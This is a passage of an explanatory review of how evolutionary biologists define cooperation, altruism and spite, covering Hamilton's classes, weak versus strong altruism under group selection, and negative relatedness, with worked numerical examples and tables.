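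The objection matters most to people who build models. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in the field, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In a large population whose members meet at random, the cooperators die out. A modeller who wants to study how this happens has to call them something while they are dying out. (West and colleagues could reply that their scheme covers only behaviour that selection has favoured, so the doomed cooperators fall outside it.)

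Requejo-Martínez would classify behaviours only by their effect on the recipient. An act is cooperative if it does not lower the recipient's fitness, so even leaving a neighbour in peace counts, and one behaviour is more cooperative than another if its recipient does better out of it. The classification therefore depends heavily on the reference point used to measure effects. Suppose that most animals in a population give their neighbours 2 units of benefit and one animal gives 1. That animal is helping compared with one that does nothing, but doing harm compared with the population average, which Requejo-Martínez suggests as the reference point when no animal is passive. The average can also change from one generation to the next, so the same behaviour can change label.

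Acts that have no effect on the actor's fitness are also hard to classify. If an act helps a sibling at no cost to the actor, Foster would call it altruism, while *Kin Selection* has a separate cell for it, "self-neutral benefit". West and colleagues' table has no cell for it, although it could still be cooperation, since their definition of that word doesn't depend on the actor's costs. Foster's choice makes sense if the purpose is to group acts by explanation, because a costless act that helps a sibling spreads in the same way as a costly one, through the sibling's offspring. But it conflicts with the idea that altruism involves a sacrifice. The choice will seldom matter in the field, because no study could distinguish a cost of zero from a very small one.

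### A label that depends on history

*Kin Selection* raises two further objections to the condition that selection must favour an act because of its benefit. First, biologists usually want to classify a behaviour before they investigate how it evolved, but under this condition they cannot know whether it is cooperation until they have finished investigating. Second, it took serious scientific work to show that natural selection can explain cooperation, but the condition makes this true by definition, because only behaviour that selection favoured would count as cooperation.

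The second objection is weaker. Under West and colleagues' definition, researchers still have to discover that the ants' help is cooperation and not a by-product like the dung. They do the same scientific work as before, but now they need it to decide whether the word applies.

The first is more serious, though West and colleagues require less knowledge of the past than it suggests. *Kin Selection* takes them to mean that selection favoured the act at some point in the past. But they wrote that they were also considering the selection that maintains a behaviour now, which biologists can observe directly in bacteria. A biologist could grow species A with B in some flasks and without it in others, and see whether high-output cells compete successfully with low-output ones. If they do so only when B is present, the effect on B probably helps keep the output high. For a bird that breeds for ten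 years, the same comparison could take most of a career. West and colleagues accepted that it may be hard to say whether some +/+ behaviours are cooperation, and replied that this shows how important the question is.

That reply doesn't fully resolve the difficulty. They had refused to use "cooperation" for the +/+ cell because biologists need a word for helping that they can use before they know the explanation. Their own condition still requires knowing part of the explanation, though a smaller part, because it leaves open whether the helper gains directly or through relatives. Someone who has just seen one bird feed another's chicks still cannot be sure that the word applies. The older definition is better on that point, and Birch preferred it on balance in 2013, while conceding that it gives odd results for cases like the elephant.

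By 2017 Birch had changed his mind and gone further than West and colleagues. He now proposed to define all four of Hamilton's classes by recent selection history instead of current effects on fitness, which amounts to classifying behaviour by its function. Huneman (2020), in *Exploring the Conceptual Foundations of Post-Hamiltonian Evolutionary Biology*, explains that Birch's criterion is whether selection has recently maintained the behaviour, whatever its origins. He compares the change to those in "function" and "adaptation", which became useful to theorists once biologists had built selection into their meanings.

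According to Carl Brusse and Kim Sterelny's review of the book, Birch extends the requirement to altruism because he needs it to keep some kinds of exploitation out of the category. If cuckoos arrive in a region where they have never lived and lay their eggs in the nests of a local songbird, the songbirds feed the cuckoo chicks and lose their own. By current effects, feeding a cuckoo is −/+, and the songbird is an altruist. But selection favoured feeding whatever sits in the nest and begs at a time when that was always the bird's own chick, never a cuckoo. On Birch's reading, the songbird is therefore a victim of exploitation.

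This is a gain, but "recent" has no sharp boundary. If species A still produces extra waste after ten generations without B, its output presumably still counts as cooperative. After ten thousand generations it presumably doesn't, and the definition doesn't specify when the change happens.

Only a type of behaviour can have a selection history, since a single act happens just once. Birch accepts this in a discussion under The Brains Blog's *Altruism in nature*. Replying to a reader who had asked why only reproduction counts, he considers an insect colony with sterile workers, no queen and no prospect of one. The workers' help can no longer affect anyone's reproduction, but he says it may still be altruistic because the label describes the typical effects of that type of behaviour, not its effects on a given occasion.

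The typical fitness cost then depends on how one describes the type of behaviour. The same post tells the legend of Sir Philip Sidney, who, as he lay dying, is said to have given his water to another wounded soldier. Another reader objected that this was not biological altruism, because Sidney had virtually no chance of having more children anyway. The typical cost is high if the type is "giving away water that one needs", but almost nothing if it is "giving away water when one is about to die".

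The labels also fit behaviours better than strategies. *Kin Selection* defines a strategy as everything an organism is disposed to do in every situation it might meet. A slime mould cell that always has enough food never joins a tower, though it would have if it had starved. The same strategy can produce altruism in one situation and selfishness in another, so "altruistic strategy" is at best a loose description.

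### When classifying is not worth the trouble

West and colleagues end their review by warning that classifying a behaviour is sometimes very hard and not always useful. It is hardest when an act has both direct and indirect benefits. Many bacteria release siderophores, molecules that collect iron, and any cell nearby can use the iron, including the one that made the molecules. If a cell loses 1 unit of fitness by making siderophores, releasing them is altruism if the iron it gets back adds 0.9 units, and mutual benefit if the iron adds 1.1. A slight change in how closely the cells are packed could move the behaviour from one category to the other. In such cases West and colleagues recommend describing who loses fitness and who gains it, without working out whether the actor gains or loses overall.

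They also concede that, because nobody can observe an animal's future, it can be better to describe the immediate effects of an act, provided one doesn't call it altruism on that basis.

Biologists can often test predictions about a behaviour without deciding how to classify it. West and two colleagues predicted how siderophore production in bacteria should change with the bacteria's surroundings and with how their population is divided, and tested this without working out whether the behaviour was altruistic. Griffin and West predicted that, among birds and mammals that breed cooperatively, helpers would favour relatives more strongly in species where help makes more difference. This prediction does not depend on how much of the helpers' own gain is direct.

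The scheme also applies to behaviour that people don't usually think of as helping, such as leaving home. Dispersal is altruistic if it leaves the disperser with fewer offspring but relieves its relatives of competition, and mutually beneficial if the disperser also benefits, for instance by finding a better habitat. The same reasoning applies to a mother's ratio of sons to daughters. West and colleagues doubted that biologists would often need to classify particular cases of either kind, but they thought such topics had been good for the field. They suggested that biologists may have settled their arguments about group selection partly because they could study questions like the sex ratio, where people have fewer preconceptions about how an animal ought to behave.

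## Weak and strong altruism, or whom the actor is compared with

Under the absolute rule that West and colleagues use, an animal that gains 1 offspring while each of its neighbours gains 3 has lost no fitness. The American biologist David Sloan Wilson instead compared the actor with the rest of its group, and by that comparison the animal has lost fitness relative to the group. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about which comparison to use in deciding whether such an animal is an altruist.

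### Temporary groups

Wilson's comparison came out of an attempt to rescue group selection, the idea that traits can evolve because they are good for groups. V. C. Wynne-Edwards had argued in 1962 that animals limit their breeding because groups that breed too fast use up their food and die out. That process needs groups that rarely exchange members. Maynard Smith calculated in 1976 that it fails if groups send out more than one successful migrant each. Field studies also found that animals bred at the rate that gave them the most offspring over their lives.

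*A Theory of Group Selection* (Wilson, 1976), a thesis built around a paper Wilson had published the year before, described a more ordinary kind of group. A caterpillar lives on one or a few plants, but the butterfly it becomes ranges over whole fields. Caterpillars on the same plant compete with each other and face the same predators. Wilson called such a set of animals a trait-group. The animals later disperse and mix, and their offspring settle into new groups.

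His example was a warning cry, illustrated here with invented numbers. One group of 100 animals has 75 callers and 25 silent animals, and another has 25 callers and 75 silent animals. In the first group, 60 callers and 22 silent animals survive. The second group has fewer warnings and loses more of its members, so only 10 callers and 36 silent animals survive. Callers survive at a lower rate than silent animals in both groups (80% against 88% in the first, 40% against 48% in the second). But when the survivors mix, 70 of the 128 are callers, so their share of the whole population has risen from 50% to 55%.

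Wilson's model reshuffles the groups every generation, much like the exception that Hamilton had allowed in 1963, and his equation shows how far actors must end up together for each kind of act to spread. Let s be the change an act makes to the actor's own fitness, and o the change it makes to the fitness of each other group member. Let V be the number of actors in the average actor's group, counting itself, minus the number in the average non-actor's group. In this notation, which is simpler than Wilson's, the act spreads if

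s > (1 − V)·o.

| How the groups form | V | The act spreads if |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population is one group | 0 | s > o |
| Animals join groups of N at random | 1 | s > 0 |
| Mothers join groups at random and each lays e eggs | e | s + (e − 1)·o > 0 |
| Every group of N contains only one type | N | s + (N − 1)·o > 0 |

When groups form at random, V is 1 because actors and non-actors have the same mix of groupmates on average, and an actor's group also includes the actor itself. Any act that raises the actor's own fitness then spreads, even if it helps everyone else in the group more.

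An act that lowers the actor's own fitness needs a V above 1, as in the third row. If each mother lays 20 eggs, selection can favour an act in which a larva loses up to 19 times what it gives to each other larva. Hamilton's rule gives the same figure, because each larva has 19 siblings in its group, all of which carry its gene in this model, and the unrelated larvae make no difference. Wilson, however, thought this result fell outside kin selection as people then understood it, because the larvae mingle freely within the group.

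Wilson concluded in his thesis that his model allowed "the routine evolution of weak altruism" but explained no trait that kin selection could not. He also thought that the argument over group selection had gone wrong by concentrating on altruism. He wanted to know whether populations maximise their collective fitness, by selfish means or any other.

### Sharing a benefit with the whole group

The usual model of weak altruism is a public good. An actor pays c to produce a total benefit b, and all N members of the group get an equal share, including the actor. The actor's own fitness changes by

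b/N − c,

and each group mate's changes by b/N. The actor therefore ends up c behind its group mates, however large b is.

That makes the act weakly altruistic, since Wilson's definition asks only whether the actor loses ground within its group. Where it falls in Hamilton's table depends on the actor's own share. If b/N is greater than c, the act is mutual benefit. If b/N is less than c, it is altruism, which people call "strong altruism" when they need to tell it from the weak kind. (Some biologists call only the first case weak altruism. West and colleagues' definition covers both, which is why weak altruism could have either sign in their table of terms.)

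If the total benefit stays the same, the size of the group can change how a behaviour is classified. With a cost of 1 and a total benefit of 3 shared equally, the actor gains 0.5 in a group of two, breaks even in a group of three and loses 0.25 in a group of four. In a group of 300, the actor's share is only 0.01, and it loses by either comparison. The choice of comparison therefore matters most when the group is small or the benefit is very large.

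The choice of comparison also matters only for traits whose benefit the actor shares, which the biologist John Pepper called "whole-group" traits. He called a trait "other-only" if the actor gets none of the benefit. An alarm call is other-only when the caller has already seen the hawk, because the bird learns nothing from its own call. If calling puts the bird at risk, it loses by either comparison, and both sides would call it an altruist.

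### The two-animal table

West and colleagues made their case with a group of two animals, each starting with a fitness of 1. A cooperator gives up x of its fitness to produce a benefit of 3x, which the pair split equally, so each gets 3x/2. An animal that doesn't cooperate, called a defector, gives up nothing and still gets half of any benefit its partner produces.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
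|---|---|---|
| **A cooperator's fitness** | 1 + 2x | 1 + x/2 |
| **A defector's fitness** | 1 + 3x/2 | 1 |

Each column shows what an animal would get from cooperating or defecting, given its partner's choice. Cooperating is better by x/2 whether the partner cooperates (2x against 3x/2) or defects. An animal that wanted as many offspring as possible would therefore cooperate whatever its partner did.

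In a mixed pair, though, the cooperator has 1 + x/2 and the defector has 1 + 3x/2. The defector is ahead by x, the whole cost of cooperating, and this comparison makes the act weakly altruistic.

Suppose x is 0.2 and 200 animals, half of them cooperators and half defectors, pair up at random. On average, they form 25 cooperator pairs, 50 mixed pairs and 25 defector pairs. The cooperators leave 50 × 1.4 = 70 offspring from the cooperator pairs and 50 × 1.1 = 55 from the mixed pairs, or 125 in all. The defectors leave 50 × 1.3 = 65 from the mixed pairs and 50 from the defector pairs, or 115 in all. The cooperators' share of the population therefore rises from 50% to 52%.

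If a cooperator produces only 1.5x instead of 3x, its own half is 0.75x, which no longer covers the cost. The defector in a mixed pair is still ahead by x, but the cooperators now leave 102.5 offspring and the defectors 107.5, so cooperation declines. The direction of selection can be predicted from the sign of b/N − c, at least when the animals pair at random, but not from the cost relative to the partner, which is the same in both populations.

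With the lower benefit, the two animals are playing a prisoner's dilemma, and with the higher one they face no dilemma. Marshall, in *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games for Studying Reciprocal Cooperation*, shows that the definition of altruism also restricts which games can model it. In the game of Chicken, also known as Snowdrift, a player does better by helping if the other won't help. Marshall could translate its payoffs into Hamilton's costs and benefits only by giving help a negative cost, which means the helper gains. He was interested in strong altruism, so he rejected Chicken and kept the prisoner's dilemma.

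### A cooperator that ends up poorer and still gains

West and colleagues' other example is less obvious, because the cooperator doesn't get its contribution back. Each animal in a group of N has 1 unit of resources. A cooperator puts its unit into a common pot, which multiplies it by m, and the whole group shares the result. Groups then compete, and the richer group has a success of 1 while the poorer group has a success of P, where P < 1. An animal's fitness is its share of its group's resources multiplied by its group's success.

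Suppose N is 4, m is 3 and P is 0.4. A lone cooperator gives up 1 unit and gets 0.75 back. Its three group mates each keep their own unit and also get 0.75, so they have 1.75 each, and the group has 6 units in total. The competing group has four defectors with 1 unit each.

| | Resources | Share of group's resources | Group's success | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone cooperator | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
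| Each of its group mates | 1.75 | 0.292 | 1 | 0.292 |
| Member of an all-defector group | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The cooperator is worse off than when it started, and it has less than half the fitness of each of its group mates. But if it had defected, all four group members would have been defectors, each with a fitness of 0.1. Cooperating raised its own fitness by 0.025 and that of each group mate by about 0.19, so the act is mutual benefit.

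In general the lone cooperator gains if

m > P(N − 1)/(1 − P),

which comes to 2 in this example. If the poorer group did somewhat better, with a P of 0.6, m would have to be above 4.5. A member of an all-defector group would then have a fitness of 0.15, and the same contribution of 1 unit would be altruism. Someone who counted resources and ignored the competition between groups would call the act strong altruism in both cases, because the cooperator always gets back less than it put in.

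The example shows how cooperation could start among defectors, but not how far it would spread. Suppose a second member of the group cooperates and the group's success stays at 1. The group now has 8 units and each cooperator has 1.5 of them, so the second cooperator's fitness falls from 0.292 to 0.1875.

West and colleagues designed the example as a criticism of research on human cooperation. In 2000 the economist Herbert Gintis published a model of strong reciprocators, people who cooperate and punish those who don't, and called them altruistic because they help unrelated people to their own disadvantage. But groups with strong reciprocators are more likely to survive, and the strong reciprocators survive with them. In a 2003 model by Robert Boyd and colleagues, pairs of groups fight over territory and the one with more cooperators wins, so one extra cooperator can win the land for its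 group and get a share of it. West and colleagues suspected that cooperation spreads in such models largely because it benefits the cooperator. They admitted that the published simulations did not separate this benefit from any benefit to others with the same genes.

Some research on cultural evolution still follows the usage they objected to. *Why cultural distance can promote*, for example, models altruism as giving something up to benefit everyone in one's group, including oneself.

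### Two populations, two objections

The biologist Alan Grafen argued for the absolute comparison in 1984. A gene's carriers compete with the whole breeding population, so the "others with which it happens to interact" are the wrong standard. In the population where cooperation produced 3x, the average cooperator left 1.25 offspring and the average defector 1.15. A definition that calls cooperation a sacrifice here ignores the cooperator's half of the benefit because the partner received an equal half.

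West and colleagues add that biologists can draw group boundaries wherever they like, and can find "group selection" by comparing groups even when there is no social interaction. Suppose a gene gives some animals sharper eyesight. Groups with more of these animals will leave more offspring, so a calculation that splits selection into within-group and between-group parts will attribute some of the gene's success to selection between groups, even though no animal has affected any other. The relative definition also blurs the distinction between direct and indirect benefits, which West and colleagues wanted the word "altruism" to mark.

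But a gene can fail to spread even if it gives its carriers an absolute gain. Suppose the 200 animals, with x at 0.2 and the higher benefit, always form mixed pairs. Each cooperator still has 0.1 more offspring than if it alone switched to defecting. Yet the 100 cooperators leave 110 offspring and the 100 defectors leave 130, so the cooperators' share falls to 46%. The two-animal table is still correct, but it doesn't show how the pairs formed. Cooperation spread in the earlier population because chance put some cooperators together, and those pairs did better than the pairs of defectors.

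Differences between groups are therefore part of the explanation even when the actor gains, which is the best argument for Wilson's approach. *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (Wilson 2017) applies the approach to a public good that an individual can provide without losing fitness. Everyone in the group gains equally, so nobody's share of the group changes, and competition within the group can't explain why the behaviour became common. In a 2007 article, he and Edward O. Wilson summarized the view: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups, altruistic groups beat selfish groups". On this view, a theory of altruism has to explain the actor's disadvantage within its group, whatever happens to its absolute fitness.

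Hamilton's theory also covers the mixed pairs if relatedness can be negative. In that population a cooperator's partner is as unlike it as possible, so r is −1. The cooperator gains 0.1 and its partner gains 0.3, so the inclusive fitness effect is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and selection opposes cooperation. Wilson's formula gives the same answer, because V is 0 and s is less than o.

### Who ends up with whom

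Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, took this point about grouping as their starting place. They separated what an animal gets from its own act from what it gets from the acts of others. In the public goods model a cooperator gets b/N − c from its own act and a defector gets nothing from its own. If the average cooperator has e<sub>C</sub> cooperators among its group mates, and the average defector has e<sub>D</sub>, they receive e<sub>C</sub>·b/N and e<sub>D</sub>·b/N from others. Cooperation spreads if the cooperator's total is larger, which happens when

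e<sub>C</sub> − e<sub>D</sub> > cN/b − 1.

If groups form at random, e<sub>C</sub> and e<sub>D</sub> are equal, and the condition reduces to b/N > c. If every group contains exactly one cooperator, e<sub>C</sub> is 0 and e<sub>D</sub> is 1, and no benefit is large enough to meet the condition. If cooperators meet only cooperators, any b above c is enough, however large c is. So whether an act gives the actor a net benefit predicts the outcome only under random grouping.

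The inequality is Wilson's 1975 condition in different symbols, with V equal to e<sub>C</sub> + 1 − e<sub>D</sub>. It is also a version of Hamilton's rule, because it rearranges to (V/N)·b > c, with V/N in place of relatedness. In a random group V/N is 1/N even though its members are unrelated, because the actor is one of the N who share the benefit and is fully related to itself.

Fletcher and Doebeli concluded that the real problem of altruism is finding out what brings helpers and help together. For example, relatives may stay near each other, or animals may help only those that help them. They also argued that the help doesn't have to come from carriers of the same gene. In their thought experiment, two unrelated genes can each make a bacterium produce a useful enzyme. A carrier of one gene benefits just as much if its neighbours produce the enzyme because of the other gene.

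This approach affects the vocabulary too. Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness*, argues that it amounts to a new concept of altruism, which accepts both weak altruism and reciprocal altruism as genuine. Fletcher and Doebeli do say that weak altruists deserve the name, because they always give their partners more than they give themselves. (That is true of the sum "others minus self" in any group of three or more, but for each partner taken singly it amounts to saying that the actor pays a cost and the partner doesn't.)

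Later work has modelled how much assortment strong altruism needs. In *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013) studied help that lowers the actor's fitness, benefits all members of its group equally and depends on circumstances. They found that such help can spread from rarity at realistic group sizes and migration rates, because carriers of the gene for it still end up together often enough. Earlier work had suggested that even modest migration between groups would prevent this.

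Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013) argue in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* that strong altruism can evolve with almost no assortment if defectors compete with each other, because this competition gives altruists an advantage. Fletcher and Doebeli's table doesn't allow for this, since a defector's own behaviour always earns it zero. Whether these altruists still count as strong altruists depends on the baseline. If an animal that stopped helping would lose even more by fighting other defectors, helping has raised its fitness by West and colleagues' test.

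### Disputes about words and disputes about outcomes

In *What is altruism?* (2004), Benjamin Kerr, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Marcus Feldman compared rival definitions and found that they differed on who has to benefit and how to assess the cost to the actor. What they called the multilevel definition requires the whole group to gain and the actor to do worse than its group mates. The focal-complement definition requires the rest of the group to gain and the actor to do worse than if it hadn't acted. Three acts in a group of two, each costing the actor 1, show the difference.

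| Total benefit, shared equally | Actor's change | Partner's change | Multilevel definition | Focal-complement definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.5 | +1.5 | Altruism | Not altruism |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | +0.75 | Altruism | Altruism |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | +0.4 | Not altruism | Altruism |

In the last row, the actor loses more than the partner gains, so the pair as a whole loses. The act in the first row causes most of the disagreement. A biologist using the multilevel definition will report that altruism can evolve in groups that form at random, while one using the focal-complement definition will report that it can't. Both are correct, and they would predict the same number of cooperators in the next generation.

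Much of the exchange that followed West and colleagues' 2007 review was of this kind. West and colleagues had already accepted in the review that kin selection and the newer form of group selection are mathematically identical and both valid. More genetic variation between groups, for example, is the same as higher relatedness within them. Wilson replied in the same journal. He called for "genuine pluralism", in which biologists would be free to use several frameworks, and said that the review contained three errors about group selection. West, Griffin and Gardner denied the errors and answered that kin selection had proved much easier to apply, even to Wilson's own examples, and that group selection had no formal theory and kept causing confusion.

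No measurement of an animal could settle which framework is more useful. Grafen remarked in 1984 that a relatedness of 0.22 means something to most biologists, while a group size and a ratio of genetic variances mean much less. Training could change which measures biologists find meaningful. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, a 2015 paper by Gardner, reports that theorists now widely agree that selection can act on groups, though they still disagree about what counts as a group's trait or a group's fitness. It also attributes part of the old controversy to a confusion between selection among groups and the much stronger idea that groups become well adapted.

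Even the equivalence of the two frameworks is in question again. In *Master Class*, a published conversation, Wilson and Birch discuss Birch's proposal to distinguish kin selection from group selection by population structure, and Wilson agrees with about half of it.

Other disagreements do change what a biologist should expect to see. Wynne-Edwards's theory predicted that animals would have fewer offspring than they could successfully raise, and they don't. If b/N is above c, helping should persist in groups of strangers that form at random, but if it is below c, helping should disappear unless helpers meet each other more often than they would by chance. The result also depends on whether a successful group can send its extra offspring into the wider population, because a gain shared by everybody in a population of fixed size changes nobody's share.

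The choice of comparison also matters in the laboratory. Suppose a biologist mixes bacteria that release siderophores with bacteria that don't, and counts both types a day later. If releasing siderophores has any cost and all the bacteria get an equal share of the iron, the producers will fall behind whether b/N is above or below c. The count measures c but does not show the actor's sign in Hamilton's table. Finding the sign would require comparing a producer among non-producers with a non-producer in an otherwise identical group that has no producer.

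## Spite and the question of which recipients count

In 1964 Hamilton marked acts that harm both parties as "counter-selected", meaning that selection should always remove them. By 1970 he had changed his mind. In *Spite*, Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001) trace the change to his discussions with the theorist George Price, after which he published a short paper, *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model*.

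In 1964, Hamilton assumed that relatedness lies between 0 and 1. If relatedness can be negative, multiplying it by a negative benefit gives a positive number, and Hamilton's rule can favour an act that harms both the actor and the recipient. This is because a gene becomes more common if its carriers leave more offspring or if non-carriers leave fewer.

### Relatedness below zero

The formula for relatedness compares the recipient with the animals that compete for the same places:

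R = (r − r̄)/(1 − r̄).

Here r is the actor's relatedness to the recipient by descent, and r̄ is the actor's average relatedness to its local competitors. R is zero when the recipient is as closely related to the actor as the average competitor is, and negative when the recipient is less closely related.

Suppose an animal has hundreds of neighbours whose young all compete for a fixed number of nest sites. Half of the neighbours are its full siblings and half are unrelated, so r̄ is 0.25. For an unrelated neighbour, r is 0 and R is −0.25/0.75, or −1/3. If the animal gives up 1 offspring to destroy 6 of that neighbour's, b is −6, and Rb is 2. That is more than the cost of 1, so selection favours the act.

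The same result comes from following the nest sites. The actor and the victim together leave 7 fewer offspring, so 7 sites become vacant and the neighbours' young fill them. At an average relatedness of 0.25, those 7 young are worth 1.75 to the actor, and it has lost 1 offspring of its own. The net gain is 0.75. (The formula gives 2 − 1 = 1 because it divides everything by 1 − r̄, which doesn't change the sign.)

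If young from anywhere in a large population could take the vacant sites, r̄ would be close to zero and the actor would have lost 1 unit of fitness without any gain. Gardner and West (2004) concluded in *Spite and the scale of competition* that local competition makes the conditions for spite less restrictive than biologists had thought.

Hamilton didn't expect to find much spite in nature. According to Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, he measured relatedness against the entire population, including the actor. The actor raises the average because it is fully related to itself, so in a well-mixed population of N animals, everybody else has a relatedness of −1/(N − 1) to it. For selection to favour spite in a population of 11, the recipient has to lose more than 10 times as much fitness as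 the actor. In a population of 1,001, it has to lose more than 1,000 times as much. Spite would therefore evolve most easily in very small populations, but Hamilton recognised that these tend to die out.

Relatedness can be much more negative if animals recognise the gene itself. Biologists call such a gene a green beard, after Richard Dawkins's example of a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and a tendency to help others who have one. If a spiteful gene has a frequency of p and its carriers harm only animals without it, R is −p/(1 − p), or −0.25 when p is 20% and −4 when p is 80%. An act that lowers the actor's fitness by 1 unit and the victim's by 6 then spreads once p is above one seventh. Foster and colleagues give the example of the red fire ant, whose workers with one variant of a gene kill queens that lack that variant.

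### One act with two names

In 1975 Edward O. Wilson gave what looked like a different explanation of spite. Harming one animal could help another, and the harmful behaviour could spread if the animal helped was a close enough relative of the one doing the harm. Honeybee workers, for example, eat other workers' eggs, which makes room for the queen's sons. Foster and colleagues put a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons at 0.15 and to the queen's sons at 0.25, so the worker gains 0.1 in relatedness each time a queen's son replaces another worker's son.

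Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter (2006), in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, showed that Hamilton and Wilson had described the same process. Their argument also weakened the distinction between spite and altruism. If a population has a fixed number of places for adults, any act that takes places from some animals must give the same number to others. An act that is spiteful towards one animal is therefore altruistic towards another, and vice versa.

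This example adapts theirs. Two grey adults and two white adults normally have two young each, and four of the eight young survive to adulthood. One grey adult can give up one of its young either to destroy both of a white adult's young or to help the other grey adult raise five instead of two. The table gives the expected number of surviving young for each adult.

| | Grey actor | Other grey | First white | Second white |
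|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No social act** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Actor harms the first white** | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| **Actor helps the other grey** | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Harming the first white adult is spite towards it and altruism towards the other grey adult and the second white adult, which benefit equally. Helping the other grey adult is altruism towards it and spite towards both white adults. Either way, the two grey adults have 2.4 surviving young in total, so both acts are equally good for a gene that only the grey adults carry.

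Hamilton's rule can also be written in two ways for the same act, depending on which recipients are counted. Suppose the grey adults are full siblings and the white ones are unrelated to them. In the harming row, the actor loses 0.2 and its sibling gains 0.6, which is worth 0.3 after multiplying by their relatedness of one half. Selection therefore favours the act, which counts as altruism. The white adults lose 0.4 between them, and their relatedness to the actor is −1 if the sibling is the standard of comparison. Multiplying this loss by −1 gives a benefit of 0.4, which exceeds the actor's cost of 0.2, so selection still favours the act when it is classed as spite. Lehmann and colleagues called the choice "merely a matter of taste".

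They also found that the sign of the effect on the actor can depend on how many animals migrate. In their model, young animals attack immigrants to their group, each group has five adults, and the attacks cost the attackers' parent 15% of the damage done. The attacks are selfish if fewer than about 19% of the young migrate, because most of the young then stay and the parent's own offspring fill enough of the vacant places to cover the cost. Between about 19% and 35%, the parent has a net loss but its relatives gain enough to make up for it, so the attacks are spiteful towards outsiders and altruistic towards relatives. Above 35%, selection opposes the attacks.

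### Three ways to add up the effects

Krupp (2013), in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*, accepted the arithmetic but argued that the labels had disappeared because of how Lehmann and colleagues had grouped the effects. His argument has three steps, which the grey and white adults illustrate.

A single total of all the fitness effects can't be used to label an act or identify the actor, because the changes add up to zero for any act in a population of fixed size. The changes are −0.2, +0.6, −1 and +0.6 in the harming row, and −0.6, +1, −0.2 and −0.2 in the helping row.

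Separating the actor from everybody else gives only two classes, because everybody else's total fitness change is always the actor's change with the opposite sign and so adds no information. The harmful act changes the actor's fitness by −0.2 and everybody else's total by +0.2, and the helpful act changes them by −0.6 and +0.6. Krupp calls acts like these, which lower the actor's fitness, sacrificial, and acts that raise it self-serving. Altruism and spite are therefore both sacrificial, and mutual benefit and selfishness are both self-serving.

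Separating primary effects from secondary ones restores all four classes. Primary effects are those on the animals in the interaction, before the young compete for the places. In the harming case, the actor loses one of its young and the white adult loses two, so the act is spite. In the helping case, the actor loses one and the other grey adult gains three, so the act is altruism. Secondary effects come later, when more or fewer young than usual compete, and they can affect every animal, including the actor. Only the total of all effects has to be zero, so the primary effects can have any combination of signs.

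Krupp names the act by its primary effects but uses both primary and secondary effects to predict whether it will spread. In the nest site example, the actor's loss of 1 was primary and the 1.75 from the vacant sites was secondary.

### Is the division principled?

Krupp argues that classifying behaviours by their primary interaction does more than restore the familiar table, because it also helps biologists work out what a behaviour is for. A toxin has to suit the bodies of its victims to work, but it doesn't have to suit the bystanders that later find more food. Secondary effects are also spread more thinly, so they affect the average bystander less.

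His best evidence comes from the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which makes siderophores that supply its neighbours with iron and bacteriocins that poison them. In a population of fixed size, both products help some cells and harm others, so their total effects don't distinguish them. But theory predicts that they evolve in different conditions, and a classification that merges the two behaviours would miss this difference. Siderophore production should increase when neighbours are more closely related and competition is more global, while bacteriocin production should increase when competition is more local and neighbours are related to an intermediate degree.

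This seems a good reason for using the primary interaction to decide who the recipients are, but a weaker one for ignoring secondary effects on the actor. Primary and total effects can have opposite signs, although Krupp, citing earlier work by Alan Grafen and Marco Archetti, writes that they have the same sign. If the grey adult in the example gave up half of one of its young, rather than a whole one, to harm the white adult, it could expect 1.09 surviving young instead of 1. The primary effect on the grey adult would then be negative and the total effect positive.

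The division also leaves some behaviour without a recipient. An animal that disperses affects its relatives only by reducing the competition they face, which is a secondary effect. Lehmann and colleagues said their own approach had the advantage of covering dispersal, in which actor and recipient may never meet.

### Harm that pays the actor back

Patel and colleagues concentrated on the actor's role in the calculation, which matters in a variation on the nest site example. The act still costs 1 and does 6 units of harm, but the competitors are now just four unrelated animals, including the actor. The actor's average relatedness to the group is still 0.25, because its relatedness is 1 to itself and 0 to each of the other three. R is therefore still −1/3, and selection favours the act just as strongly.

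But now the actor's own young take a quarter of the 7 vacant sites. The actor loses 1 offspring and gains 1.75, so its direct fitness rises by 0.75. It has no relatives in the group, so none of them gain. The act is selfish, although the formula is the same as it was for spite. When the actor was one of several hundred neighbours, its own share of the vacant sites was tiny, and nearly all of its genetic gain came through its siblings' young.

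Patel and colleagues avoid the confusion by keeping the actor, the victims and the unharmed bystanders in separate groups. They count everything the actor gets back towards its direct fitness, and measure its relatedness to the victims against its relatedness to the bystanders. If the actor harms its neighbours indiscriminately, victims and bystanders are equally related to it on average, and R is zero. Such harm can spread only if it raises the actor's direct fitness, which makes it selfish. Spite therefore requires kin discrimination, some way of directing the harm at less closely related individuals.

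Super-territories are usually interpreted as spite. In 1979 Nancy Knowlton and Geoffrey Parker proposed that animals might defend more land than they need in order to deprive others of it, and called this indiscriminate spite. Their model predicts a territory size of 1/(aN), where N is population size and a is the number of offspring an animal gives up for each extra unit of land. If a is 0.05, the predicted size is 1 unit in a population of 20 and 2 units in a population of 10. Patel and colleagues obtained the same sizes, but in their version the larger territory evolves because it reduces the competition that the owner's offspring face, and it does so most effectively in a small population.

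Fights between male fig wasps may also be selfish rather than spiteful. The males fight over the females inside a fig, and they fight much more fiercely when there are fewer males. This looks like spite because the fighting is so dangerous. But when there are few males, each one gains a large share of the matings that a dead rival would have had. If the males don't spare their relatives, the fighting is extreme selfishness.

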